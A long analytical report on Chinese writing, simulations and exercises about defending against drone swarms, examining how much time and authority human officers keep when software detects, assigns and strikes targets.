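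Parts of this plan were at least a year old. In July 2021 Yang and Gao described efforts to strike mother ships, other platforms and network nodes, and they used a similar slogan, "group against group" (以群反群). The groups they list are strike aircraft, artillery, air-defence troops and armour, which are mostly crewed today, so the slogan does not mean swarm-versus-swarm combat. They discuss drone swarms separately, noting that some countries were testing collisions between swarms and that Britain's air force had formed a swarm unit in April 2020. The repeated advice to attack mother ships and nodes suggests that this idea had some support in PLA circles, but two articles are much weaker evidence of a settled plan to ram one swarm with another.

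Engineers are also more cautious about ramming than the July 2022 article, which suggested it might remove the threat completely. Li Keyong, Li Chuchen and Cai Yunze (2025) call swarm-on-swarm interception an important method, but they regard a shared picture of the fight as its core. Interceptors that view the attackers from different angles have to match their images and agree which dot is which attacker, despite large errors in position. In 2026 Sun Dawei and colleagues wrote that ramming drones could still hit only slow targets that manoeuvre little. Zhong Weiliang (2024) proposes using a simulator to explore the tactics of autonomous defensive swarms.

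### What the four functions ask of a person

The categories of detection, soft kill, hard kill and camouflage group counter-swarm measures by their physical effect rather than by how much judgement they need.

In the journal articles that Ditter summarises, detection means both finding drones and telling friendly ones from enemy ones, so an error at this stage undermines any later permission to strike. In research, software already does much of this work. Ye Juhang, Fang Yuyuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of radars under mass attack, in which a central program assigned targets to the radars and each radar then scheduled its own searching, confirming and tracking. "Confirming" here is a radar task and does not mean that an officer checks the target.

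Soft kill includes jamming drones, deceiving them and breaking into their networks. Yang and Gao cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011, which they attribute to electronic deception. Mistaken jamming is often easier to reverse than a mistaken shot, because the jammer can be switched off. But jamming can also disrupt friendly radios, and false navigation signals can misdirect uninvolved aircraft.

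Hard kill is the broadest function. Its targets include the drones in the air and their ground control stations, launch sites and communication relays. It therefore covers both ramming a drone and shelling a control station with ten people inside, although the shelling needs far more justification. A rule that let software carry out "hard kill" on its own would permit both, unless it also limited the targets.

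A defender can use camouflage without deciding to engage. Smoke, nets and dummies make the swarm waste time or attack the wrong target, and the defender can set up nets and dummies hours beforehand. People debating how to approve shots faster can easily overlook these measures, which reduce the number of shots needed.

### Four bands of distance and the time they allow

In a 2024 article, Xie Weipeng, Wu Tong and Qi Tongshuai set out the most detailed Chinese scheme for combining these functions. According to Ditter, they divide the swarm's approach into four bands by distance from the target.

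The times below for the swarm to cross each band assume a speed of 180 km/h (50 metres per second, or 3 km a minute), which Sun Dawei and colleagues give as the upper end for small drones. A draft Chinese standard of February 2026 for military and civilian counter-drone systems, *军民通用低空航空器反制系统技术要求*, sets a similar speed limit. It defines "low, slow and small" aircraft as those flying below 1,000 metres and slower than 200 km/h, with a radar cross-section under 2 square metres.

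| Distance from target | Time at 180 km/h | Main measures | What a person could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 200 km | Over an hour before arrival | Satellites, radar and high-altitude drones find the swarm; long-range artillery hits launch sites | Whether to attack the launch sites |
| 200 to 50 km | 50 minutes | Warning aircraft and radar track the swarm; jammers and air-defence missiles attack it | Whether the swarm is hostile, what to jam and how many missiles to spend |
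| 50 to 5 km | 15 minutes | Directed jamming, microwaves, lasers, guns and armed drones | Which weapons to use, when to launch interceptors and where they may fly |
| Under 5 km | 100 seconds | Rapid-fire guns, lasers and microwaves; smoke and false targets | Whether to open or cease fire as a whole |

Defenders have the least time in the last band, which is only a ninth as long as the third. Faster drones shorten the time in every band. At 720 km/h, the last three would take 12.5 minutes, 3 minutes 45 seconds and 25 seconds.

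Beyond 200 km, a person has the most time to decide and the most serious decision to make. A launch site may have a crew and may lie on enemy territory, so shelling it could start or widen a war. The 2019 proposal from the Academy of Military Sciences would have let machines run air defence but kept politically sensitive actions like this one under direct human command. Ditter describes long-range artillery hitting the launch platforms in the 2024 scheme but does not say who orders the strikes.

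**From 200 to 50 km.** Fifty minutes is enough to consult a superior, compare reports and check for friendly aircraft, provided that the defender can detect the swarm. A ground radar often cannot, because its view ends at the horizon, roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the drone in metres. A radar on a 20-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres until it is about 48 km away and has already left this band. Warning aircraft have a more distant horizon because they fly higher, which helps explain why the scheme includes them.

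If the mother ship releases its drones 30 km from the target, the defender has only ten minutes to deal with them. Any decision before the release has to be about the mother ship itself. The scheme uses missiles and jamming in this range band, and Ditter again does not say who approves their use.

**From 50 to 5 km**, the scheme uses armed drones to attack the swarm, so swarm-versus-swarm combat would fall mainly in this band, which the attackers cross in 15 minutes. If the defender's interceptors fly at the attackers' speed and are to meet them 5 km out, they have to take off when the attackers are 10 km away. The attackers take 13 minutes 20 seconds to get from 50 km to 10 km, so one officer would have almost 17 seconds for each of 48 targets. The officer had 0.75 seconds per target in the earlier example, in which two swarms started 2 km apart.

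Those 17 seconds are less useful than they look. An officer who approves a strike on a particular drone ten minutes before the collision identifies it only by a mark on a screen, and the drones may change places, split up or merge in the meantime. Jiang Jianxiong, Gui Yang and colleagues (2024), of the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, discuss how to detect such splits and mergers when tracking dense groups. If the software loses track of which drone is which, early approval of individual targets means little. Approval of the whole group is more robust, but it leaves the final choice of targets to either the interceptors or their pilots, and the scheme does not specify which.

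Within 5 km, the scheme uses lasers, microwaves and rapid-fire guns to saturate the swarm. One officer taking five seconds per target could approve 20 in the last 100 seconds, if the guns needed no time to aim and fire. Approving each drone makes little sense when the weapons are meant to saturate a swarm, but an officer could still order them all to fire or stop. To stop them in time, the officer would have to notice a problem within seconds, such as a friendly helicopter entering the area. Here too, Ditter does not say whether an operator, a commander or a program makes the decision to fire or stop.

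The scheme is about matching weapons to distances, and it may leave out who controls the engagement because the ordinary chain of command is assumed. The omission is not a proposal to remove people, but it means that the most detailed Chinese plan of this kind is not evidence for either human or machine control.

### Who decides in the technical reviews

Later technical writing assigns more of the process to software. *Technologies for Intelligent Reconfiguration of Counter-UAV Swarm Kill-Chain* (2026), by Wang Huaji, Sun Liang and colleagues from two PLA units in Gansu province, proposes a kill chain that rebuilds itself as the fight changes. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. In this paper, the steps are detection, positioning, tracking, decision, strike and assessment. If the enemy jammed a radar, for example, software might give its task to a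 camera and assign the target to a different gun.

The abstract lists "decision-making" as a step but does not specify whether a person or a program makes the decision. Rebuilding the chain also complicates any approval an officer has already given. An officer who approved gunfire over an empty field may not have agreed to a microwave beam across a nearby airfield. If each substitution needs fresh approval, the chain loses much of its speed, but without that requirement the officer has in effect approved any weapon the software might choose.

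Chen Lirong, Luo Junsong and colleagues (2024), computer scientists at a civilian university, also turn to intelligent algorithms in their review after describing the limits of traditional methods, partly because swarms have become more autonomous. This is a milder version of the argument from speed. It supports better software but does not show that the software needs authority to strike.

Software that recognises an attack earlier could help a person decide how to respond. Duan and colleagues describe ideas from a 2025 air force competition for analysing a swarm's behaviour in flight and predicting its intent. They say this gives defenders time to decide on interception at several levels. Jiang Jianxiong and colleagues propose a similar tool, a Bayesian network that updates the probability of each possible intention as new evidence comes in.

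Invented numbers can illustrate the principle. Suppose one in ten approaching groups intends to attack, and a sudden descent occurs in 80 per cent of attacks but only 10 per cent of other flights. After a descent, the probability of an attack is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47 per cent. A second, independent sign with the same rates raises it to about 88 per cent. The program can calculate this almost instantly, but whether 88 per cent is enough to open fire depends on how bad a mistake would be. An officer can make that judgement during the approach or set a threshold beforehand. Duan and colleagues do not say who should use the window, but they describe the whole field as moving toward machine perception, joint decision-making and fast response.

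Yang and Gao predict that people's work in the loop will shrink greatly, but they do so in a passage about uncrewed forces attacking crewed ones. On defence, they write that the leading military powers are developing longer-range warning, rapid identification and "autonomous interception" (自主拦截). They evidently approve, since they warn against falling behind, but they do not say whether an officer should authorise an autonomous interception before it starts or be able to stop it.

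The clearest call for rules comes from a review by Sun Dawei and colleagues, who are outside the PLA. They want counter-drone systems to respond more autonomously in sudden situations and to use AI in assessing threats. They also want regulations that settle who may operate these systems, who bears responsibility, and how approval and supervision should work. The two demands conflict if somebody has to approve each response as it happens, but not if approval comes beforehand. The review does not explain how advance approval would work.

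### When the target is a machine

The argument that autonomy matters less when the targets are machines does not appear in either PLA Daily article or in the reviews by Duan and colleagues and by Sun Dawei and colleagues. Ditter does not report it from any of the Chinese texts in the CNA survey.

In *Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels Based on Sea and Air Unmanned Clusters* (2024), Sun Feng of the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute proposes defending against explosive drone boats on the principle of "uncrewed against uncrewed". Cheap boats and drones with limited autonomous decision-making would patrol an area, quickly confirm suspicious intruders and strike as soon as they found them. In the abstract, Sun justifies this by the platforms' low cost, near-real-time coverage in all weathers and a deeper defence around valuable targets, but does not argue that autonomy is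 more acceptable because the attacking boats are uncrewed. Confirming what a suspicious boat is matters more than the "uncrewed against uncrewed" principle, since it might turn out to be a fishing vessel with a crew.

The absence of the argument does not show that Chinese authors reject it. Engineers may assume that shooting down a drone needs no special justification. But some of what they write counts against the argument, because it suggests that attacking an uncrewed target can still cause harm. Sun Dawei and colleagues warn that a rammed drone can fall on people below, that microwaves can damage other electronics and that false navigation signals can lead lawful flights astray.

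Yang and Gao also argue that acting against an enemy's uncrewed systems easily escalates a war, even when the defender only jams, blinds or captures them. The attacker can disguise its preparations as civilian activity, while the defender has to respond openly by military means, which has consequences for diplomacy and public opinion. If they are right, deciding to act against a swarm can require political judgement even when the swarm is uncrewed, but they do not say who should make that decision.

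## Simulations and engineering studies of one swarm against another

In Chinese simulations of one swarm fighting another, software picks the targets and fires. An engineer has to specify what does this for the simulated fight to begin, whereas an author writing about tactics can leave open who authorizes a strike. It is less clear whether the engineers are recommending that software make these decisions or left people out because a model is easier to build and run without them.

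### Autonomous defenders

*Technological Development and Enlightenments of Foreign Autonomous Defensive Drone Swarm* (Zhong Weiliang, 2024) makes the plainest recommendation, which is to defend against large swarms with an autonomous defensive swarm. Zhong, who works at an electronics research institute in Chengdu, argues that countries will have to defend against large swarms because countries all over the world are developing them. The paper starts from a combat concept by VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and considers how a simulator could help engineers find tactics for one swarm against another.

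Zhong then discusses the techniques that would make such a swarm autonomous. One is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward that measures how well it did. This method explains much of the interest in simulators, because the software has to lose many fights before it wins reliably, and few armies would pay to lose that many real drones.

An autonomous swarm can still wait for an officer's permission to strike, but Zhong's abstract mentions neither an operator nor a rule about permission. It also deals with foreign technology, so it shows that a Chinese engineer considers the idea worth importing, not that China plans to use it.

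### A swarm fight as eight tasks

In *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe more fully what software would have to do. "Incomplete information" means that the drones cannot see or hear everything, because of jamming, distance, bad weather or enemy deception. The review uses the OODA loop to divide a swarm fight into four parts with two tasks each.

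| Step of the loop | Part of the fight | Tasks for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Situation assessment | Work out which side has the advantage; rank enemy drones and air defences by threat |
| Orient | Inferring intent | Predict the enemy's next movements; classify its purpose, such as attack, reconnaissance or a feint |
| Decide | Task planning | Assign targets to drones; plan their routes |
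| Act | Manoeuvre | Attack together; pursue and surround |

"Decide" has a narrower meaning here than it does for an officer, because at this step the software works out which drone should attack which target. None of the eight tasks is to determine whether the swarm is permitted to attack at all.

Human judgement can still enter through the numbers. Xue and colleagues give a simplified formula for assigning targets, in which the software looks for the assignment with the highest score J:

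J = ω₁ × (total gain) − ω₂ × (total loss)

The gain from a target is its value multiplied by the probability of destroying it. The loss covers the distance flown, the resources used and the time spent. The score for an attack is the gain multiplied by ω₁ minus the loss multiplied by ω₂, so a higher ω₁ makes the swarm bolder and a higher ω₂ makes it more cautious. In an invented example, a target has a value of 10, the chance of destroying it is 80 per cent and the expected loss is 5. With both weights at 0.5, the score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the attack is worthwhile. With ω₁ at 0.3 and ω₂ at 0.7, the score is 2.4 − 3.5 = −1.1, so the swarm does better to leave the target alone.

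A commander who sets the weights before launch therefore influences every engagement without approving any of them. But the weights only balance gains against the swarm's own losses. The formula has no term for the chance that the target is a friendly aircraft, or for harm to people below. An engineer could add these terms, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give a mistaken attack on a helicopter, for example, relative to destroying an enemy drone.

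Xue and colleagues do not describe setting the weights as a way for a commander to exercise judgement. Situation assessment also uses weights, to combine each side's advantages in angle, speed, distance and height into a single score. The review counts it as progress that newer methods calculate these weights objectively and so avoid people's subjective influence. This remark is about accuracy and is hardly an argument against commanders, but the review treats human judgement as a source of error in the calculation, whereas an officer might see that judgement as a check on it.

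The review does cite a simulation, by Shin and colleagues, in which an autonomous combat program worked with human pilots. It had only two aircraft on each side, so it shows that a study can include people at least at that scale.

Dong Xiwang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system*, adapt Boyd's OODA loop to swarms by adding an "interaction" step at the start. Boyd described a single pilot, but the drones in a swarm have to exchange information before they can act as a group. The full cycle is interaction, perception, cognition, decision and execution, and each step has its own technology, from self-organising networks to coordinated guidance.

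In this paper, each drone communicates with a limited number of neighbouring drones. The abstract mentions no link to an operator, although one would have fitted naturally into the new step. An ordinary explanation is that the paper covers only how drones cooperate with each other. Ignorance of the operator's role is unlikely, since the reference list includes a study of human-in-the-loop threat assessment for an underwater vehicle, and Dong Xiwang's page at Beihang University lists a post as deputy secretary-general of China's professional society for command and control.

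### One decision framework, step by step

*Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (Dong Zhaoqi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a system chooses its actions in practice. Five of the six authors are at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The sixth, Lü Jinhu of Beihang University, also co-wrote the paper on the extended loop, so the two works are not fully independent.

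The team starts from a weakness of fixed rules. They are easy to inspect, but several can apply at once in a crowded fight. One rule may require a drone to attack an enemy in range while another requires it to flee because it is outnumbered. The drone can then flip back and forth between the two, which the team calls jitter, or get stuck in one, which it calls deadlock.

Their solution gives each machine five possible states. In the search state it looks for enemies, and in the escape state it moves to safety. In the cooperate state it calls for help and approaches its teammates, and in the support state it joins a teammate and coordinates with it. The track state contains two actions, locking on to an enemy and launching missiles, with no approval step between them. The machine chooses among the states as follows:

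1. It collects the position, speed and current state of itself, its teammates and the enemies.
2. Three neural networks process these three sets of data, and the one for teammates gives more weight to the most relevant of them.
3. A further network combines the results into a probability for each possible next state.
4. The machine enters the state with the highest probability and carries out its actions, and the cycle starts again.

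The team trained the networks by reinforcement learning. The reward rises with progress toward the goal and falls with costly actions, deadlock and jitter.

The fourth step matters most for human control, because the machine acts on the state with the highest probability, however small the margin. Hypothetical probabilities of 51 per cent for tracking and 49 per cent for escaping would put it in the track state, just as 98 and 2 would. The framework has no threshold that makes the machine hold fire and ask an operator when the margin is small, though a designer who wanted a person involved could add one.

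The team tested the framework and three simpler methods in simulations with 3, 5 and 10 machines, against enemies that followed fixed rules. The framework won almost all of its games, including more than 90 per cent in what the team calls large swarms, while plain if-then rules did worst. Ten machines are few for the counter-swarm literature, and an enemy with fixed rules is the most likely to suffer from jitter.

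The team also staged a fight between six wheeled vehicles armed with lasers, three on each side. Cameras tracked every vehicle's position and sent it to a command centre, where software worked out the red team's strategy and sent it to the red vehicles. The red team was therefore a centralised swarm by Zhang and Wang's definition. The blue team followed fixed rules. One blue vehicle met two red ones, switched back and forth between tracking and escaping at 42 and 55 seconds, and was out of the fight soon afterwards.

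This is weak support for the premise that whichever side waits loses. The blue vehicle lost time because its rules conflicted, and no officer was involved. It was also alone against two, and a vehicle outnumbered that way usually loses even with a clear plan.

People wrote the rules and chose the rewards but had no part in the fight. The paper prefers rules to a pure neural network partly because people can follow the reasoning, and it aims to prevent "bizarre behaviors" on the battlefield. People therefore exercise some judgement beforehand over how the machines behave in general, but they set no limits on where the machines may fight or what they may attack.

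The distances and speeds in the simulation would have left no time for a person to act anyway. A machine detects enemies within 2 metres, can hit them within 1.5 metres and moves at up to 1.5 metres per second. Two machines approaching head-on at full speed cover the half-metre between detection and firing range in 0.17 seconds. To give an operator five seconds at the same speeds, a machine would have to detect enemies 16.5 metres away, but the arena measures 22 by 15 metres.

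These dimensions suit small laboratory robots. The simulated fights are fast partly because the space is small, so they do not show the pace of real combat or prove that people are too slow for it. In the 2024 scheme that divides a swarm's approach into four bands, the attackers need 15 minutes to cross the band where armed drones would meet them.

### Hawks against pigeons

*China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes*, a Wall Street Journal report of 24 January 2026, brought the best-known Chinese test of one swarm against another to a wide audience. According to Inbox.lv's summary of the report, engineers studied how hawks select prey and trained defending drones to find and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. They trained the attacking drones to evade the defenders as pigeons do. In a test of five against five, the defenders destroyed all the attackers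 in 5.3 seconds. The work earned a patent in April 2024. BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* identifies the engineers' institution as Beihang and counts it among seven universities with strong links to China's military.

Five kills in 5.3 seconds is a little more than a second for each, too fast for an operator to approve them one by one. But the figure measures only the fight itself, and an officer could have approved an attack on all five targets during the approach. If the drones on both sides flew at 40 metres per second, a speed assumed here for illustration, a hawk and a pigeon flying straight at each other would together cover only 424 metres in 5.3 seconds, so the timing must have started when they were already close.

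The hawks' rule for choosing targets also reflects a judgement somebody made in advance, that interceptors should go for the most vulnerable attacker first. That attacker is the quickest to destroy, but it may not be the most dangerous. A ship's captain might prefer the interceptors to go first for the drone about to hit the bridge, even if it is harder to catch.

The test was probably a computer simulation. Inbox.lv describes the work as modelling and mentions no flights, and related studies from the same university ran on computers. *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method*, a Beihang University patent filing published in January 2021, describes a blue swarm of 50 drones that looks for the red side's base and attacks it, while 50 red drones try to intercept them. The inventors ran the example in MATLAB, a standard technical computing program, on a computer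 with 8 gigabytes of memory. Their program scores each combination of the two sides' options, then works out how often each side should use each option so that the other cannot exploit a predictable pattern.

The 2021 filing introduces drones with the stock phrase "unmanned platform and manned system", meaning that nobody is on board but people are still part of the system. Its six steps run from setting up the battlefield to reporting the result, and none involves a person. The phrase and the steps are consistent if people order the mission, since the patent covers only what happens during the fight.

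Two journal papers from Beihang developed the idea further. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a more realistic flight model, in which the drones turn, climb and roll like aircraft. *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024) uses optimal assignment to divide the hawks among the pigeons and tests the method in simulation.

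Duan Haibin, who led the modelling reported by the Wall Street Journal, is an inventor or author of all three earlier works, so they count as one line of research. Xue's review is also connected to this research, since its grant number directly follows one listed by Tong and colleagues, which suggests that one state AI programme funded both.

Chinese defence companies, along with institutes and universities with military ties, have filed at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the beginning of 2022, according to Inbox.lv. The American total was about 60, including at least ten from Chinese organisations. These filings reflect a large research effort, but China has not published a doctrine for using drone swarms, as the China Aerospace Studies Institute noted in its own survey of swarm patents.

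### What the models leave out

Xue and colleagues write that current models are too simple compared with real fights and that the simulated enemies adapt poorly. Most experiments assume ideal conditions, without outside interference, broken drones, delayed information or abnormal behaviour. Although the review is about incomplete information, only one of the six methods it compares for assessing the situation allows for it, and three deal with one drone against another.

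Some engineers are trying to strengthen the simulated opponents. A Chinese patent application, *Collaborative maneuvering decision-making method in multi-unmanned plane air combat game countermeasure*, describes software that models the enemy's strategy and predicts how the enemy will respond. This should make the simulated fight harder, but a real enemy would try to make the prediction wrong.

Mistaken identity bears more directly on human control. In the simulation from the Beijing Institute of Technology, every machine belongs to one of two teams, and any enemy within detection range is always recognised as one. The vehicles in the ground test were marked with team colours. A real sky may also contain birds, the defender's own returning drones, and a helicopter the operators were not told about.

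As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20 harmless objects are near the fight and the software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for an attacker. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. An operator who caught half of these mistakes would reduce it to about 10 per cent. In a simulation that contains only red and blue drones, the risk is zero and the operator has no such mistakes to catch.

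Some of the models leave no place for civilians because their mathematics assumes two sides with opposite aims. Tong and colleagues, for example, treat the fight as a differential game, in which both sides adjust their movements continuously. They prove that the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing only its own. The game has only these two players, so it cannot represent an airliner crossing the area.

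The rewards have the same gap. The Beijing Institute of Technology's reward does not penalise attacks on the wrong target, so the software cannot learn to avoid them. The reward in *Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning* (2025), a study from Northwestern Polytechnical University, even makes the drones' strategies more aggressive. Aggression is a sensible way to win a simulated fight in which everything on the other side is a legitimate target.

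Jamming can block an operator's approval, so a model that included both jamming and an approval step could strengthen the case for letting drones act alone, or for settling permission before launch. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how electromagnetic interference, conflicting sensor data, and changes in weather and terrain combine to disrupt a swarm's communication, perception and control. Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, list poor connections and weak onboard computing among the conditions that loitering munition swarms will face in combat.

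Moving from a simulation to real drones is difficult even without an enemy. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University cited by Inbox.lv, considers the main challenge to be getting the algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat. At a drone conference in July 2025, Duan listed perception, control and self-organising networks as remaining problems, according to Huanqiu, but also claimed that China had caught up with the world's leaders in imitating animals and had overtaken them in some areas.

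Research in other areas of AI has advanced quickly since then, so some of these limits may not last. More capable software could well make fewer mistakes in telling drones from helicopters. But the approval step is missing because nobody included it, so better software would not fix that.

### An argument for autonomy or a modelling convenience

One practical reason for leaving people out is that the software makes too many choices in training for a person to take part in each. Dong Zhaoqi and colleagues trained theirs over 100 simulated fights of up to 512 steps each. Ten machines each choose a state at every step, which makes up to 512,000 choices. A person who spent five seconds on each would need almost 30 days without sleep, and no research team would do this, whatever it thought about human control.

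That explains why no live officer takes part in training, but engineers could still simulate one. They could delay each launch by a few seconds and give the simulated officer some chance of noticing a mistake. By varying the delay, the detection range and the number of harmless objects, they could measure how many more drones a swarm loses when launches need approval, and how many mistaken attacks approval prevents. As the Lanchester calculation suggested, much would depend on whether approval came before the enemy was in range. None of the Chinese studies described here reports such a test, so they cannot show that a swarm with a person in the loop loses.

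*Multi-unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative confrontation method and system* (2022), a patent application from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, criticises existing methods for taking too long to decide and for assuming unrealistic conditions. Those methods are algorithms, so the complaint about speed is not about human officers. A faster algorithm may leave an officer more time, if the designers choose to use the time that way.

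Most of these researchers have narrower aims than removing human supervision. Dong Zhaoqi and colleagues want to eliminate jitter, and Dong Xiwang and colleagues want drones to cooperate. Zhong argues outright for autonomous defence because large swarms are a serious threat. That is a reason to want a good defence, but it does not settle who should authorise it. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Research progress in decision-making for unmanned intelligent swarm system and control*, name the interpretability and safety of swarms among the main challenges for future research. An engineer who considered human supervision obsolete would have less reason to care whether people can interpret what a swarm is doing.

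The lack of a human operator in these simulations is therefore mostly a modelling convenience and weak evidence of what the PLA intends. It could still have consequences if the software is fielded. A commander can keep some control without changing the algorithms by choosing when to launch the swarm and where it may fly, but approval of individual targets would have to be built into the software. In the framework from the Beijing Institute of Technology, this change looks simple. Machines fire missiles only in the track state, so an engineer could require an operator's permission before a machine enters it. But the other machines were trained to coordinate with ones that fire at once, and it is unknown how they would behave while one waited for permission. To find out, the team would have to retrain the swarm with the delay included.

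## Exercises, equipment and purchasing records

The simulated swarms had no operators, but soldiers and technicians appear throughout the drills and demonstrations that China has made public, moving equipment, watching screens and aiming jammers. Viewers can rarely tell who picks each target or who permits the strike. The most explicit statement about this comes from a sales video for a system that directs artillery-style strikes and has little to do with air defence.

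### The drill of October 2026

The brigade in CCTV's film belongs to the 75th Group Army and was training in the Gobi Desert. In Feng's account of the broadcast, air-defence units received orders to move and took up their positions. After radar detected the swarm, they used lasers and microwaves, then interceptor drones and finally guns. Exercise controllers then ruled that the enemy had located the position, so the brigade had to move to a new one and continue into the night.

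People made the decisions at the start and the end, when someone ordered the units forward and the controllers forced them to relocate. CCTV attributed the steps in between to "units" or to the equipment itself, so it is unclear whether people or software assigned the interceptors their targets.

Jia Jingcheng, a serviceman, told CCTV that the exercise tested the troops' ability to assess complex threats from the air and to combine several methods of attack. His account suggests that people decided which kind of weapon to use against which threat, but it does not show who chose the individual drones to hit. CCTV also reported that the brigade's missile-gun system, a six-barrel cannon with four short-range missiles, can operate as part of a network or without one. It did not claim that the system fires without a crew.

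The film is good evidence that the PLA has interceptor drones and practises launching them after using lasers and microwaves, an order similar to that in the 2024 scheme of four range bands. It does little to show that the interceptors work, because CCTV gave no figures for attackers, interceptors or hits, and the attacking drones may have flown a course that the defenders knew. CCTV also did not describe the interceptors as a swarm.

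### An officer who judged the formation

*反无人机训练成为步兵“必修课”* (Gan Weipeng and Pan Zhicai, 2026), a PLA Daily article from the following month on counter-drone training for infantry, describes another exercise by a brigade of the 75th Group Army. The squad's counter-drone operator tried to jam an approaching drone, but the rotor noise grew louder and a whole formation attacked. A grenadier then hit the lead drone with a counter-drone gun, and the rest of the squad helped break up the swarm.

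If the attack failed because the swarm lost its leader, the other drones must have depended on that leader, like the followers in Zhang and Wang's comparison with wolves. A distributed swarm should be able to continue after losing any one drone, so the squad may have practised against an easier opponent than the theorists have in mind.

The same article describes the clearest example of a human decision in any of these drills. During an assessment, the umpires declared a battalion commander dead, and a political instructor surnamed Ying took over. When a formation of drones came in low, Ying judged where it was heading and ordered the companies to fire on it together. Ying made one decision about the whole formation and left the aiming to others. An officer can still make that kind of decision when there is no time to approve every shot. The article is partly a morale story, in which Ying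 fails a first test with the counter-drone gun, practises hard and passes, so it shows how the PLA wants officers to behave and may exaggerate how well Ying performed.

Yam News's *解放軍至少四大戰區強化反無人機訓練* (2026), a summary of a South China Morning Post report, describes counter-drone training by units from at least four of the PLA's theatre commands, the regional headquarters that run its operations. Much of the training is in concealment. One brigade covered hot equipment such as rocket launchers at night, and scouts elsewhere tried using insulating blankets, wet soil and turf to evade thermal cameras.

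Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, told the newspaper that the PLA is developing counter-drone weapons, doctrine and training across the whole force. He warned that brigades experimenting separately may duplicate work and end up without uniform procedures. Generalising from Ying's battalion is therefore risky, because other brigades may have different rules about who can release an interceptor.

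### Lessons from Ukraine

Much of this activity follows the war between Russia and Ukraine. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, measured how quickly China learns from it. Dominguez (2026) describes their method in *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?*, a report for the South China Morning Post. They read more than 90 Chinese texts from 45 publications, dating from July 2022 to August 2026, and followed five innovations:

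- attacks by uncrewed boats
- small piloted drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which makes them hard to jam
- interceptor drones
- raids like Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine launched drones from inside Russia against bomber bases on 1 June 2025
- the organisation of drone units

For each new method, researchers looked for the dates of its first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis of it, and the first public sign of it in PLA training or equipment. Chinese analysts usually described a new method within four months, but the PLA generally took a year or more to put it into practice.

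The PLA Navy held its first known drill against uncrewed boats in August 2025, 35 months after a Ukrainian one washed ashore near Sevastopol. At the other end of the range, a PLA brigade practised against a drone raid only four and a half months after Spiderweb. Lee and Bondar inferred the connection to Spiderweb. CCTV's coverage of the drill did not mention Ukraine, and an army might well have scheduled such a drill anyway. More than 20 drone operators took part in the mock raid. If each flew a separate drone, the drones were what Zhang and Wang call a pseudo-swarm.

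Lee and Bondar found that many Chinese authors study the war from the standpoint of the side under attack, and that lessons about defence appear in new equipment fastest. This helps explain why a televised drill already includes interceptor drones. Chinese analysts are also interested in command, and DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that this interest extends to Ukraine's Delta system.

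Ukrainians fighting drones with drones have reason to want autonomy because they are short of pilots, whereas the Chinese argument is about speed. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* quotes Lyuba Shipovich, who runs an organisation that helps to train Ukrainian soldiers in drone defence, as saying that nobody can expect to have 700 operators for 700 drones during a mass strike, and that AI removes this limit. Software that steers each interceptor would ease the shortage even if an officer still had to approve the launch, so the PLA could adopt this lesson in full without taking people out of the decision to strike.

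The PLA may misread the lessons of the war in Ukraine. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, argues that the PLA's heavy investment of money and thought in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones probably skews what it learns. On that view, Chinese officers may treat Ukraine's cheap interceptors as support for the swarms they already wanted. Cheung and McReynolds's *Autonomous Battlefield* (2025) likewise found Chinese experts drawing lessons about autonomous systems, but the simulated Taiwan scenarios it describes use drones mainly to prepare and support an invasion. Militarnyi's *CSIS* (2026) reports two further limits from Lee and Bondar's study, the PLA's lack of combat experience and its rigid, centralised command.

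### One person and 200 drones

China has shown far more of its attacking swarms than of its interceptors. On 20 January 2026 CCTV broadcast a test by the National University of Defense Technology and said that a single soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm* identifies the launcher as the Swarm I, a truck that carries 48 drones, so a swarm of that size needs at least five trucks. Yicai Global's *CETC Breaks Record for Biggest Fixed-Wing Drone Swarm* records an earlier launch of 200 drones by CETC, the state electronics group.

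According to CCTV, the drones divide the work among themselves. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, explained that they do this by "autonomous negotiation" over the links between them. A soldier who "controls" 200 drones cannot fly each one or even watch it closely, because glancing at each for one second would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

In a simple version of such a negotiation, each drone announces its distance from every task, and the nearest free drone takes each one. If drone A is 2 km from a radar and 3 km from a truck, while drone B is 5 km from the radar and 4 km from the truck, A takes the radar and B takes the truck. Nobody on the ground has to assign the tasks. A person may still have put the radar and the truck on the list, but CCTV's account doesn't cover that step.

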